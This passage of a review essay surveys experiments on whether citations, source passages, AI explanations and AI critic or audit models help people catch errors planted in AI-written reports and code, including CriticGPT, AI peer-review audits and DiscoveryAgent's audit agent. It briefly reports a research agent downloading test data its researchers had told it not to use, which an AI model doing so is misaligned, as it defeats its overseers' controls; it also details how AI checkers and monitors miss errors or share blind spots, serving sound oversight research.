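Most of these results fit the explanation that an aid helps readers find errors if it looks different beside a wrong claim than beside a right one, and if readers can see the difference quickly.

Citations, justifications and uncertainty marks can change how much people trust an answer in general without showing which claim to doubt. A citation number looks the same whether the cited page is relevant or random, and a broken link looks like a working one until someone clicks it. A fluent justification looks much the same whether the answer is true or false, and so do uncertainty marks when they are overconfident.

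Readers can often see the difference between a false claim and a source passage placed beside it. If the answer places a study in Alberta and the passage places it in Scotland, the reader can see the conflict in seconds. Program code may contain the same information, but many readers can't interpret it. In a long source page, the conflict is there but takes work to find.

The idea also accounts for why self-contradictory explanations did less harm than consistent ones, since the contradiction was a sign of the error. It fits the red marks in Law and colleagues' experiment too, because those marks appeared only on false claims. A warning that is always right shows readers where to look, but it makes their own check almost unnecessary. When a warning is imperfect, readers still need the evidence beside it to recognise a mistake.

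A passage helps only if the program selects the right one. The program in the CSIRO experiment looked for paragraphs that shared words with the answer. For claim 2 in the four-day-week answer, a similar program might select a paragraph about higher productivity and miss the one containing "self-rated". The claim would then seem supported, which could be worse for the reader than seeing no passage.

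No experiment has tested this explanation directly. The studies used different people, questions and measures, so comparing their results is much less reliable than comparing groups within one study. A better test would use the same planted errors and change only the aid.

### How far the results carry over

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers who spent less than half an hour on subjects in which they had little at stake. Someone checking a medical guideline or a safety report might be more careful. But even the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study missed at least 28% of the errors planted in reports on their own fields.

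The tasks were also short. In the CSIRO experiment, people judged 15 separate answers, and the researchers excluded those who rarely opened the supporting material. A manager with a 40-claim report has to decide which claims to check, keep checking after finding many sound ones, and notice when several claims depend on the same mistake. None of the experiments measured all of this, so ordinary readers probably find a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

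The share of wrong answers was unusually high as well, at 30% to 50% in the four experiments that included wrong answers by design. When errors are rarer, readers may become less alert. The same detection rates would also have different consequences. Suppose a report has 40 claims and two of them are wrong, and suppose that the derived rates from the CSIRO experiment still hold:

| Aid | Errors caught, out of 2 | Sound claims rejected, out of 38 | Judgements right |
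|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 1.5 | 3.5 | 90% |
| Retrieved passages | 1.6 | 6.0 | 84% |
| AI explanation | 0.8 | 0.7 | 95% |

The explanation group would now have the highest overall accuracy, although it would still miss most of the errors. Accepting all 40 claims without reading anything would also give an accuracy of 95%. Readers given passages would catch twice as many errors as readers given explanations, but nearly four in five of the claims they rejected would be sound. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do and how long it takes to recheck a rejected claim.

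Also, most of the planted errors were false statements that contradicted an available source or calculation. None of the experiments removed an important source and tested whether readers noticed, so they don't show how often readers would catch a missing source like source D.

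## Whether an AI checker helps people find planted errors

A second AI model can do some of the checking that readers tend to skip. It reads the finished answer, the sources and any record the first system kept of its work, then lists the claims that may be wrong and explains why. A person decides which objections are justified. For the four-day-week answer, a good checker would flag claim 2 and quote the sentence in source B that contains "self-rated", so the manager could judge that sentence instead of reading all four documents.

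A checker can miss errors or flag sound claims. False flags waste the person's time and may lead them to delete something true. An experiment has to count both kinds of failure, but several experiments count only missed errors.

### CriticGPT and the cost of a longer list

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early test of this arrangement, on computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model to read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, and to attach comments to the lines it thought were wrong. They needed bugs whose location they already knew, so they paid contractors to plant them:

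1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor runs an existing AI critic on the code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly.
4. The contractor ranks several critiques of the edited code, including the description from step 2.
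5. A reward model learns to predict such rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well on it.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors reviewing the code without help, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of:

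reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique comments on two passages and scores 1.0, and another comments on five and scores 0.4. The first ranks higher when m = 0.1 (1.2 to 0.9), and the second ranks higher when m = 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6). The researchers could therefore choose how many false alarms to accept by setting m, but they did not know which setting would help human reviewers most.

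Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering.

Seeing an AI critique made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs correctly solved a hard competition problem. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation, because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic one attempt at each program.

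### What checkers find without a person

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Three runs of the same model caught no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

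GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it caught. Litvak did not check the comments that didn't match a planted error. Some may have identified real flaws in the original papers and others may have been false alarms, so the results don't show how much of a reader's time the comments would waste.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave the reviewing systems a clean copy of each paper. AI judges and calculation programs assessed every definite objection to the clean copies. The false-alarm rates below are the share of those objections that were clearly wrong.

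The table compares Skepthical, the researchers' own system, with GPT-5.5 under three different prompts. Skepthical combines models from three companies, opens cited papers and tests calculations with code. The short GPT-5.5 prompt is 471 words long and lists four kinds of error to look for, while the long one gives detailed instructions in almost 6,000 words.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | False alarms, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False alarms, machine learning |
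|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

GPT-5.5 with the short prompt found almost as many errors as Skepthical, but its objections to the clean astrophysics papers were six times as likely to be false. Litvak's method would have scored the two about equally. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections to general issues. These rates probably understate how much time a reader would waste, because they exclude vague complaints and don't count ambiguous ones as false.

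Altered citations, the planted errors most like claim 2, were the hardest to find. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of them, and no other system in the main comparison found more than 26.7%. The ten capable systems found an average of only 24% of even the most blatant ones, such as a sentence that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could download the cited papers but never did, whereas Skepthical is programmed to download them. Skepthical's citation check still missed many errors, mainly because it checks only some of the claims and had not selected the altered ones.

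In machine learning, some systems matched or slightly beat Skepthical on citations. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had already been trained on much of that literature. That training wouldn't help with an obscure survey like source B, so a checker for deep research reports should be required to open the source.

### Why an orderly record helps an auditor

A checker can do much more if it has a record of how the first system reached its conclusions. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves each request to its sub-agents, the result, the agents' conversations and the version of the code in use at that point. An audit agent, a language model with tools for searching files, can then trace a claim in the final report back to the analysis behind it.

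To test this, the researchers took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report on classifying stars and corrupted 25 of them. They changed numbers, exaggerated effects or removed caveats, for example. They made five such sets and had GPT-5.6 Sol label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. They measured its success with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged claims that were corrupted) and recall R (the share of corrupted claims that it flagged):

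F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, because precision would be 0.5 and recall would be 1. The auditor must therefore have missed most of the corrupted claims when it lacked the record, which is unsurprising because plausible false numbers look like true ones.

The auditor also did worse with the records of two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent, even though the evidence was in their files. Queen and colleagues traced the misses to how the files were organised:

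- A Kosmos report raised the share of stars with data in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits noticed, because the summary of the dataset pointed to another file that held the true figure.
- Another Kosmos report lowered the rate at which the program confused two rare kinds of star from 43% to 34%. Five of nine audits caught this. The right figure was in the output of a code notebook, not in the main table of results.
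- The coding agent's report dropped a warning that the same data had served both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this, because the evidence lay in separate experiments that no single record connected.

An auditor that finds one plausible figure may stop before it reaches the right one. The three systems also wrote different reports, so some corruptions may have been easier to spot than others. However, DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage when the researchers compared corruptions of similar difficulty.

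The auditor's F1 score of 0.965 is high partly because half the claims were corrupted. If precision and recall were both 0.965, the auditor would have wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the sound claims. At the same rates, in a 40-claim report with two errors, it would on average find 1.9 of the errors and flag 1.3 sound claims. Only 59% of its flags would be right, and F1 would fall to 0.73. The list would still be useful, because a reader would have only about three claims to check.

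A more serious limit is that the test measures only whether claims match the record. If DiscoveryAgent had made a mistake in its analysis but reported the result accurately, the auditor would have been right to label the claim supported.

### People with the audit agent

Queen and colleagues also gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to review a paper with 36 planted errors. The paper described one of DiscoveryAgent's projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations. All eight had the paper and the code, and four of them, chosen at random, also had the saved record and the audit agent.

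| Average per person | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four people without the audit agent found one planted error between them. The difference is large, but each group had only four people. Even if the agent had no effect, a random split would assign the four people who found the most errors to the audit group one time in 70.

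The comparison also changed several things at once. The first group had no saved record, and the researchers told them not to use any AI tools, so the study can't separate the benefit of the orderly record from the benefit of having any AI help. A fairer comparison would give the first group a coding assistant, since a reviewer would normally be free to use one.

Even with the agent, people found fewer than one in ten of the planted errors. These reviewers had to decide what to ask about, whereas the auditor in the first experiment had a list of 50 claims to label. An hour may have been too short to ask about everything. Of the 33 problems they reported, 19 matched no planted error, and the study doesn't separate which of those were real faults in the original paper and which were false alarms.

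### When the checker shares the writer's blind spots

If the checker makes the same mistake as the writer, its approval only makes the error look safer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens when two models judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. The share of false claims that both accept is:

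p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. In results from one of the researchers' methods, the average correlation between mistakes was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family. At that correlation, both would accept 9.8%. Pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, which would lower the 9.8% only to 8.2%. Halving the second model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the 9.8% to 6.3%.

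The results also suggest that pairing models from different families is a weak safeguard. With that method, same-family pairs accepted 9.8% of false claims and different-family pairs accepted 8.9%. With a second method, different-family pairs did slightly worse. Neither model in these tests had written the claims, though, and a writer and its checker might share more mistakes.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested actual reviews of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was different. The records of Claude's reviews are also less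 reliable than the others because they don't include the model's original output.

Adding checkers helps less than the vote count suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the example of eight out of ten AI judges agreeing. If three of those eight share a blind spot, their votes are worth less than three independent opinions.

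The best reply to this objection is to give the checker different evidence, whichever model it uses. Any model that reads only B's headline will probably approve claim 2. The auditor rose from 0.268 to 0.965 entirely because it had access to the record, since the model and the claims stayed the same.

### When people believe the checker too readily

In the CSIRO experiment, people who read an AI explanation missed most of the planted errors, and a checker's reasons could mislead them in the same way. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of a checker's output people should see. Its AI checker searched the web, judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, and got 87.7% right. On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it got 60.5% right, while a majority vote of people got 71.3% right. Leaving those sentences to people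 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the doubtful sentences. Showing the AI's verdicts and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only its search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But as people gained practice, this evidence stopped helping them, and the help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

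A checker for a long report could follow this approach by marking a claim and showing the relevant passage without a verdict. The mark would still suggest that something is wrong, and nobody in this study had to choose which sentences to examine.

People can also weigh a checker's arguments well. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study became more accurate as they compared an AI checker's evidence with the reasons for the existing labels. In the DiscoveryAgent study, the audit agent alleged a statistical error but withdrew the allegation after a reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper. In both cases, people had specific evidence to compare with the checker's argument.

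### Planted errors and natural ones

In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than natural bugs, which the AI had made by itself. But the natural bugs all came from answers in which a person had already noticed a problem, so the comparison leaves out the ones that nobody noticed. Planted errors could still be easier to find than AI mistakes in general.

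Experimenters largely decide how hard planted errors are to find. AI models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first version, so he made the errors subtler. Queen and colleagues removed both the obvious errors and those almost impossible to find in an hour. A detection rate such as 71% therefore applies only to the set of errors it was measured on, but a comparison of two checkers on the same set is more likely to hold for natural errors. Huang and colleagues tried to make their planted errors realistic by basing them on a pilot study of mistakes in real reports.

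Training on planted errors can also narrow the range of errors a checker detects. One version of CriticGPT learned to ignore types of bugs that were rare among the planted ones, and it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs.

Two studies provide some direct evidence on natural errors. Jain and colleagues used unaltered sentences. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", and had people review those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, so the difference reflects its ability to pick out suspicious answers as well as any help it gave reviewers.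 Even in that group, most of the problems it reported did not lead to a much lower rating.

DiscoveryAgent's audit agent also found a serious fault that no one had planted. During the protein project, the system had downloaded test data that the researchers had told it not to use. The audit agent identified the round in which this happened. The researchers then restored the record from before the download and reran the later rounds with tighter controls.

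### Errors with no place in the text

When an answer omits a point, such as a warning in one of its sources, there is no text for the checker to underline or the reader to click. To make the error locatable, the checker has to state the missing point and name the claim it would change, for example, "Claim 5 should mention that most trials had no control group."

For one of the omissions that every system in his study missed, Litvak deleted a paper's preregistration details and its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Preregistration means publishing a study's plan in advance. Without this information, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only favourable results. A careful reviewer would ask for it because papers in the field normally include it. A checklist of expected statements would give the checker a place to record a missing one, but it would work only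 for omissions that someone had anticipated.

For less predictable omissions, the checker could compare the answer with everything the system had read. If D is in the record, the checker can flag that D's warning is missing from the answer. Queen and colleagues' first experiment gives some support for this, because the corruptions included removed caveats. But the auditor was given a numbered claim to examine each time, which showed where a caveat might belong. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models were poor at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and the edited document.

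If the first system never found D, the checker would have to search again for evidence against the conclusion, so a manager would pay for part of the research twice.
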